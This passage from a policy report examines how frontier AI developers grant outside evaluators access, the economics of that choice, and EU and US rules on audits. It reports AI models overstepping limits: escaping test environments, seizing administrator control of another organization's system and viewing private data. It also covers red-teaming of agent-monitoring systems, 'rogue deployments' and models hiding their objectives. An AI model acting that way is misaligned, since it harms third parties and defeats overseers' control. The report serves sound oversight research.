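That assessment also shows why the missing evidence matters. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. Because the conclusion depended on judgment, other experts need to see the evidence to tell whether they would judge it the same way. This would matter less if the hidden evidence had been a single number, which a reader could reasonably trust METR to have read correctly.

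The redaction right did not prevent METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So far, the clause seems to limit the evidence readers can see more than the conclusions.

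Most agreements also give the developer time to respond before publication. A few weeks to repair a weakness is normal, but after a long delay the report may describe a model nobody uses any more. Readers can see how long the delay was if the evaluator prints the date the developer received the report beside the date of publication.

### Unreleased models

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. The restriction is awkward after the Hugging Face incident, because an evaluator bound by a clause like this could notice the warning signs of another such incident and be unable to publish them.

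OpenAI has some reason for the restriction, because competitors would learn from test results how strong its next model is. Delaying the results until the model's release would protect most of that information. Transluce has not announced such a delay, so the report may never cover the internal model, even after the public can use it under another name.

Readers can at least see that the restriction exists. They should treat silence about internal models as no evidence either way about what Transluce found. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal oversight of the company. If the committee later acts without explaining why, outsiders might suspect that a withheld finding was the reason but couldn't confirm it.

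### Escalation

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the committee, which Transluce may also approach directly. Being able to appeal is better than having to argue with the person who refused the request, and an independent committee may be more willing than a product team to allow disclosure of an embarrassing fact.

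Every step of an appeal is within OpenAI or the foundation's board, and the agreement names no outside arbitrator. Appeals affect a report mostly by taking up time. In a six-week pilot, an evaluator who spends three weeks appealing for a set of records has three weeks left to read them, and may decide that the appeal isn't worth it. Outsiders should look for both refusals and how long the disputes over them lasted. Transluce's promise to publish declined requests would reveal the refusals, though perhaps not the length of the disputes.

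### Is the access "employee-like"?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed really allowed to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack", she said, referring to the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Employees need to talk freely with colleagues and read their messages to do much of their job, so the access she described was not employee-like.

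The assessors' own descriptions support this. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo Research argued on September 29 that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it joined a pilot with "scoped rules of access", which it accurately called a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilots. He thought they could plausibly satisfy the White House accord but did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge.

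OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company would share what it learned to help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that these assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". They can see checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as their projects require. Outside testers could see very little of this a year earlier.

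Both descriptions are true, but the critics have the stronger argument about the pledge. The lack of an agreed standard does not explain the gap, because the Forum had published its conditions two months before the pilots, and an ordinary reader knows roughly what an employee can do. OpenAI's best defense is that a first phase should be small. Slack contains private messages and customers' problems as well as safety discussions, so it is reasonable to work out how to protect that material before giving assessors access. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will test that defense. The pilot was a first step if assessors then get wider contact with staff and can publish results on internal models after release, but if the same restrictions return, a forecaster should assume that OpenAI intends to keep them.

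### Scoring the agreements

The table applies the six tests from the section on meaningful access. "Partly" does not count as a pass.

| Agreement | Depth | Choice of questions | Time and resources | Legal protection | Freedom to publish | Open eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Pass | Partly | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Pass | Partly | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail |
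| OpenAI and METR | Pass, for one training run | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Probably fail | Fail |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Pass, for its narrow question | Partly | Narrow pass | Partly | Fail | Fail |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Partly | Probably fail | Fail |

These agreements give evaluators far deeper access than anything universities have, but they do worst on publication. The two are connected because the deeper an evaluator looks, the more of the evidence is confidential. A broad redaction right therefore removes more from a report based on deep access than from one based on a customer's account. A right to redact any "non-public information" is far too broad to pass the test.

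Legal protection is rated "partly" throughout because an evaluator working with the developer's permission has little reason to fear a claim of unauthorized access, but the agreement also binds it to confidentiality. A mistake about what is confidential could lead to a dispute that a professor testing the public product would never face. None of the announced terms guarantees that an evaluator will keep its access after a critical report.

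If a developer offered one of these agreements to a university unchanged, it would count as partial access in the forecast.

### What a university would need

Anthropic has named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These four and OpenAI's other three assessors make seven organizations, none of them a university. Individual academics may work with some of them, but in that case the developer has approved them as members of another organization's team.

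Security is the most obvious obstacle and perhaps the easiest to overcome. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, automatic checks on new logins, and a system that escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Few academic departments work like that, and even METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. But OpenAI's assessors work at the company's premises on the company's devices. A professor who did the same would not need to keep a developer's secrets on a university network, so the university would have to vet a few people rather than rebuild its computer systems.

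The schedule is harder to meet. Six weeks on site in December and January, or four months in San Francisco, suits an organization whose staff do this work full time. A professor would need a sabbatical or someone to cover their teaching. Developers could help by announcing projects a year ahead or by letting a team work from a secure room at its own university. A doctoral student could more easily spend four months at a company but would be taking a bigger risk, because a redaction could remove the central chapter of their thesis.

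For that reason, the publication clause would have to change most. A workable version would adopt the Forum's limits on redaction and let researchers publish results on an internal model once the model is public. It could also let a few outside reviewers read the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement, so that a journal could have the paper checked even if its readers couldn't see everything. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Universities are good at repeatable tests, but nobody can repeat a test on a checkpoint that only six people have seen unless the developer keeps the checkpoint and lets a second team use it.

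Conflict-of-interest rules would also affect academics differently. Professors consult for AI companies and hold shares in them, and their departments accept donations and computing credits. A ban on equity is simple to apply to the two or three people on a project, but a ban on any financial dependence could exclude a whole university because of one donation to its engineering school. A cooling-off period that barred evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two would make many doctoral students hesitate to take part, since the large developers are among the most attractive employers in their field. It would make sense to apply the financial rules to the research group and to keep cooling-off periods short for students.

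Even if all of this were settled, the developer would still choose its evaluators. Anthropic's requirements of expertise and independence could become the basis of an open call, with a deadline and a written reason for each rejection, but neither company has announced one. Until one does, a university's most realistic way to get access is to lend a researcher to METR, Apollo or Transluce. The researcher would learn a great deal, but would be bound by the questions and publication terms the host had negotiated.

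## What developers gain and lose by granting access

Developers have given a few specialist organizations deep access to their systems, while offering professors little more than credits and free subscriptions. This is partly because a developer gets much of the benefit of outside testing from its first few evaluators, while the risk of a leak grows with each one it adds.

### Finding faults early

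In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later sent one person each to do the same at OpenAI, for a total of six weeks of labor. According to METR, both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities. METR's report on the second, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

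The developers' own staff could in principle have found these weaknesses. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes large developers' practices, acknowledges that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often notice errors in how it ran them. It also says developers need outside experts in fields their own staff may not know well enough, such as biological weapons.

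A developer may do better to search its own records for very rare faults. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a university group with $1,000 in credits, enough for 667 agent tasks, would have about a 3% chance of seeing such a fault. Three hundred such groups would almost certainly see one, but the developer already has the logs. Academics are more useful to a developer when they ask questions that its staff haven't thought of.

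### Credibility, staff and rivals

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper outside testing to make governments, regulators and the public more willing to believe a company's safety claims. Anthropic gives a related reason for using evaluators. It wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

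Investors and insurers might value those conclusions too. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including the risk that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that can't estimate a potential loss has good reason to want an outside report, but one from METR or Accenture would probably be as useful as one from a university.

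Access may also help a developer keep its staff. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Safety researchers are scarce, so losing one to a rival is expensive. But nobody has shown that outside testing prevents such departures, and this benefit is the hardest to measure.

The last benefit is keeping up with competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum letter links to calls for embedded evaluators from five executives, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Once the first executive had spoken, a rival that stayed silent would have looked as if it had something to hide. But the executives promised access to embedded evaluators, so a company can match its rivals without admitting any academic researchers.

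### Staff time, leaks and accidents

Working with evaluators takes employees' time. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR. If 300 university groups each asked 24 questions and each answer took half an hour, answering them all would take 3,600 hours, or about a year of full-time work for two employees.

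A large developer can easily afford the expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its funds on hand at $131 billion. But the few people who can answer a hard question about a model are often busy preparing to release it. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person, which would save those people some time.

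Developers could lose far more from leaks. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Anthropic evidently takes theft seriously. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protection for its weights and trade secrets.

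Even careful evaluators make mistakes. A METR researcher exposed a key to the organization's account for public models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used it for three weeks. Their traffic was hard to distinguish from METR's own heavy testing, and The Stack adds that METR had free access, so no bill alerted it. The loss came more from the key's lack of a spending limit than from giving outsiders access. If 300 university groups each had a key capped at $1,000 and thieves emptied every one, the developer would lose $300,000, half the $600,000 it lost through METR's single key.

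Outside tests can also cause harm directly. Almazora describes sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems. Someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic has since suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes a report that the testing company Irregular was involved in similar incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If a professional testing firm can be involved in such accidents, a developer has reason to worry about 300 laboratories running agents with their safeguards off.

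### Copying a model from its answers

Developers also worry that rivals will distill their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. A professor who makes 30,000 runs to rule out a rare fault sends about 45 times as many as the average account in that group, often with nearly identical prompts. A filter for heavy, repetitive use would therefore tend to flag the professor before those accounts.

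How much a rival could learn depends on the kind of access. A collection of refusals and jailbreaks from the public model would be poor training material, and rivals can already buy ordinary answers. The raw chain of thought is much more valuable because it shows how the model reached each answer, and a rival could train a weaker model on those steps. The risk of such distillation is a good reason to limit who sees the raw reasoning, but it does little to justify refusing a safe harbor for testing the public product.

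### Bad publicity and lawsuits

An unwelcome finding harms a company less if its competitors share it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four developers in its report had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. If Meta had been the only developer to give METR access, the headlines would have been about Meta. A professor, by contrast, usually tests whichever model is available and may well name one company in the paper's title.

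Findings can also become evidence in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company had rushed the safety testing of the model he used. In May 2025, a federal judge let product liability claims against another chatbot company proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Anthropic warned investors that it could face claims of negligence, defective products and failure to warn, and that the law is unsettled on whether an AI system is a product or a service.

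Failure-to-warn cases depend partly on when the company learned of the danger, which a researcher's report documents. The company's lawyers can use the report to show that it took care if it repaired the fault within a month, but the plaintiff can use it against the company if it did nothing for a year. A developer that expects to fix faults slowly therefore has a reason to avoid receiving reports. Avoiding them offers limited protection, because courts may also ask what the company should have known, and researchers can publish findings about public models anyway.

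Litigation also gives developers a reason to prefer contractors to academic researchers. A company's lawyers can commission a test and argue that the results are privileged, meaning that opponents have no right to see them. They can't claim privilege over a published paper. Selling shares adds to the legal risk, because investors can sue a company that misled them about a serious danger, and they could cite a paper that contradicts the prospectus as evidence. Anthropic filed its prospectus while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

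### The decision as an inequality

A developer that considers only its own interests should grant access when

*F* + *C* > *S* + *L* + *P*

A developer that grants access gains *F*, the value of faults found early, and *C*, the value of credibility, staff morale and keeping up with rivals. It loses *S*, the cost of staff time and computing; *L*, the expected loss from leaks, misuse and copying; and *P*, the cost of bad publicity and lawsuits over the findings.

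The table works this out for deep access to unreleased models. Every figure in it is invented to show how the model behaves.

| Term (illustrative figures) | Three vetted organizations | 300 university groups |
|---|---|---|
| *F*: serious faults, worth $5 million each | 6 faults: $30 million | 40 different faults: $200 million |
| *C*: credibility, morale, rivals | $20 million | $30 million |
| *S*: staff and computing | $2 million each: $6 million | $200,000 each: $60 million |
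| *L*: a leak costing $500 million | 1% chance each: $15 million | 2% chance each: $499 million |
| *P*: $1 million per fault | $6 million | $40 million |
| **Net result** | **Gain of $23 million** | **Loss of $369 million** |

The universities find far more faults, but the risk of leaks still makes them the worse choice. If each of *n* groups has a chance *q* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is about 3% for the three organizations and 99.8% for the 300 groups. The calculation assumes that a second leak does no further damage. To break even, each university group would need a leak risk of about one in 1,000, a tenth of the risk assumed for the vetted specialists. The assumed $500 million may even be too low for a company that earns about $5.6 billion a month.

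The result changes if the same 300 groups test only public models, with a safe harbor and modest credits, because they have no unreleased models or internal documents to leak. Suppose each group costs $10,000 to support, and there is a 10% chance of misuse costing $50 million. Suppose also that the groups find 15 serious faults, worth $75 million in total, and the developer gains $10 million in credibility. The benefits are then $85 million and the costs $23 million, including $15 million for publicity and lawsuits. On these numbers, a developer should give a few evaluators deep access and many researchers protected access to public models. Developers have started to grant the deep access but not the protected access, which suggests that they value academics' findings less than this example does, or expect protecting people who attack their models to cost more.

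Developers may judge their own interests correctly and still make the wrong decision for everyone else. If a chatbot's bad medical advice harms people who never sue, the fault costs the developer little, so finding it adds little to *F*. The public would value that finding much more. This difference is the main economic argument for making access compulsory.

### How developers have behaved

If the model is right, the developers that gain most from a reputation for safety should grant the most access. Anthropic fits this prediction. METR has reviewed its risk reports since October 2025, and Anthropic was the first developer to give METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic is also unusually free to grant access. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct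 affects. After the share sale, its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, so investors who dislike the expense of granting access will find it hard to block.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model's dangerous abilities before release. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, is among the executives who have since called for embedded evaluators. A signed agreement with a named evaluator would be better evidence of change at the company than Musk's call.

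The timing of access is less conclusive. Outsiders have often had short test periods just before launches, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's deeper arrangements became public after the Hugging Face attack, with METR's test of the company's monitoring in October and the embedded pilots in November. But METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March, months before either company disclosed its incidents.

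Incidents therefore can't explain all of the change. By autumn, the developers also had the White House accord to honor and rivals' pledges to match, and Anthropic announced METR's access 11 days before filing to sell shares. Any of these could have prompted an announcement that month. Another serious incident would probably widen access for specialists, but no incident is yet known to have widened it for universities.

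### Reputation or a need for findings?

One view is that companies admit outsiders mainly to look responsible. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports appear in its system cards. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only "the minimum information necessary". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to embed evaluators even if other companies don't, but to take the other steps for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. Embedding evaluators is among the less demanding steps, so a company that wanted credit for caution without falling behind would likely make the same promise.

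The opposing view is that developers need the findings. Anthropic warned investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Outside methods could help a company with that problem. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire also seems unlikely to be for publicity, since the results go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside evaluators more than three weeks and unlimited requests. If it did, it can't have gained much credibility from the testing, because it would not name the evaluators.

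Developers probably grant access both to get useful findings and to improve their reputation. The need for findings explains why they let outsiders attack their monitoring, while reputation better explains when they make announcements and why they control what is published. Neither motive gives universities much bargaining power, because a well-known nonprofit provides more credibility than an unknown laboratory, and specialists already cover the dangers that worry developers most. Academics have the best chance of gaining access in subjects where developers lack expertise, such as the effects of chatbots on children or failures in less common languages.

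### What holds universities back

Universities would struggle to use deep access even if developers offered it. Apollo Research is committing six people to its pilot at OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 months of labor. A professor with two doctoral students would need eight months to match that, with no teaching or other projects.

Academic researchers are also short of computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about one in ten of the academic researchers it surveyed had access to the H100, then one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. The chips have changed since, but the size of the models has too. Remote access to a model on the developer's computers would solve part of this problem, though the researcher would depend on the company for every experiment.

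Confidentiality conflicts with how universities work. A doctoral thesis normally has to be public, and many research universities refuse projects whose results they can't publish. American export rules also exempt fundamental research, meaning work that researchers intend to publish freely. A sponsor can check a paper for its own proprietary information without ending the exemption, but a right to approve or block the paper may end it. If the project involves controlled technology, the university might then need a license before some foreign students could take part. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, which require written approval before publication, could cause this problem. A narrow redaction right with a deadline would be much safer.

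The Frontier Model Forum also wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. A laboratory that has never held a developer's secrets has no record of protecting them. Developers could let new groups begin with less sensitive material, such as old checkpoints, and earn deeper access by keeping it secure.

Meanwhile, the companies are hiring the people who could do this work. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and co-author Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including some at Stanford and the University of Texas. The evidence is anecdotal, but the companies have an attraction that universities can't match by raising salaries. Company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has, and the essay cites an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work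 for each day of human labor. If developers let professors study unreleased models from their university posts, fewer would have to leave to do the research they want.

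## What governments can require

If developers don't find it in their own interest to give academics access, a government can require them to. So far, no law in the European Union or the United States gives an academic the right to test a closed model. Most of the new rules require developers to publish safety plans, and the strictest will require them to hire an auditor.

How much a rule helps a university depends on whom it binds, whether it requires access for outsiders, and whether academics qualify. It also depends on what a developer risks by refusing, and from what date.

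### The European Union's power to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to any company, including American companies, that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, but the Act lets them use their own staff.

Article 92 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to conduct its own evaluation of a model. It can do this when a developer's documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The fine for refusing access can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.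 For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if its revenue continued for a full year at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

The Act also set up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. If the Commission appointed a professor for that evaluation, the professor could inspect a closed model without the developer's consent, a power that no American law provides. But the professor would be answering the Commission's questions under its confidentiality rules, and so would not be free to choose the questions or publish the findings. An EU law on online platforms lets vetted researchers apply for the platforms' data, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

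The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026. Investigations usually take longer than four months, so the lack of a publicly known fine is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Its first demand for access to a model's weights would be much more informative, because the developer might challenge it in court.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

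The Act states developers' duties in general terms. A *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives companies one accepted way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on outside evaluation, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission promised signatories some leniency in the first year if they acted in good faith, and that year ended in August 2026.

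A signatory must have both its own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate a model before releasing it. The Code waives the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one the company has already assessed, or if the company looked early for outside evaluators and found none who qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

The provisions on released models are more useful to universities. A signatory must provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to its most capable released version and to that version's chains of thought. The evaluators must also get the version with "the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. The signatory must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", and it needs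 the evaluators' permission to train its models on their tests.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

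The Code comes closer to meaningful access than any program that Anthropic or OpenAI advertises to academics. The promise against retaliation works as both a legal and a technical safe harbor, because closing a researcher's account over a jailbreak study would be technical retaliation. The limit on delay protects publication, and the published criteria come close to open eligibility. The Code offers less depth of access, since evaluators get no right to fine-tune the model. It also concentrates on systemic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a study of bad medical advice might not count.

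The main weakness is that each company decides how many evaluators are adequate and which applicants to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, but their research credits cover only public models, and the usual usage policies still apply. They could argue that METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes are already an adequate number, though the Commission could reject that argument. A professor who asked a signatory for its criteria and got no reply would have a specific complaint, unlike one relying on a company's goodwill.

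### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law requires them to disclose outside testing but not to allow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees, so they don't help academic researchers who publish unwelcome findings.

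New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers above the same revenue threshold. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act doesn't give academics access either. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a developer will worry more about the publicity than the fine.

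Illinois went further in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors will need some access to a developer's records and staff, so the law does compel a form of access, but professors can't use it for their own research.

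These laws may not last. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and had officials draft a national law to override them. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national framework, which Congress had not enacted as of July 2026. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028, the Illinois audits might never start. Academics would also lose the disclosures that show which developers use outside evaluators, but not direct access, which the state laws don't give them.

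The Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies while investigating possible consumer protection violations. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power could also help enforce voluntary pledges, because a company that advertises independent testing it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers.

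The documents and testimony go to the agency, which has no duty to share them with researchers. If the investigation ends in a settlement, a professional assessor will probably conduct any outside review. The agency's 2019 order against Facebook, for example, required independent reviews of the company's privacy program for 20 years.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord fills two pages, including the signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarized it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

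- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them

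The accord creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation for now.

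The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, it agreed on the first deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

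These deadlines suit universities poorly. The EU's Code gives the example of a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, but only 19 business days fall between the meeting and the end of the year, so such a call could not close in time. A company that hasn't chosen an auditor will therefore probably hire a firm it already knows. The order is also odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would check.

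The accord doesn't define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes it for not specifying auditors' qualifications, defining independence or addressing conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these points. The omission could in theory help universities, because nothing stops a developer from naming a professor as its evaluator. If the government requires accreditation, as Desai suggests, most professors will find it harder to qualify.

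A similar pledge followed in Europe. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines. A company could keep the testing promise by using the evaluators it already has.

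### Governments that restrict access

The US government has also been limiting who may use new models. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to ask AI companies for early access to their models, according to NOTUS. Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as voluntary and reported that Trump had canceled a May signing because an earlier version might have slowed American companies down.

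By July, the administration had to approve the partners that received Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, the companies had chosen the partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources said the government was dictating access. If the sources were right, a university that wants one of these models has to satisfy both the developer and the government. The government's criteria would also have to be public for such a program to pass the test of open eligibility.

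Researchers outside the United States are in a weaker position. A House of Commons committee warned in July that British scientists could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee pointed to recent American restrictions and asked ministers how Britain would depend less on foreign companies and governments.

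Britain's AI Security Institute, which usually tests models before release, ran into this problem on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model that month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

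Yet in December, the institute published tests of newer models from both companies. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. So the institute had early access to at least one Anthropic model within seven weeks of the September reports.

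The two sets of facts are consistent if the White House asked for a delay rather than a permanent refusal, and Politico described the request as temporary. The December results don't show that the September reports were wrong, because the two cover different models. They also don't show when the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been public for about two weeks when the results appeared. The most likely explanation is that American officials now get access to models first, and the institute gets whatever time remains before release.

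A delay can still do much of the harm that a refusal would. If the institute normally had three weeks with a model and American testing took two of them, it would have one week left to find faults that the developer could fix before release. A British university lacks the institute's government backing and long-standing agreements with both companies, and a developer that has to delay an allied government's testers is unlikely to admit foreign academics before them.

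### Do audit laws help academics?

| Rule or pledge | Whom it binds | Outside access | Do academics qualify? | Penalty and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | Yes, if the Commission demands it | Only as the Commission's experts | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer accepts them | Fines under the Act, since August 2026 |
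| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, only disclosure | No | Up to $1 million per violation, since January 2026 |
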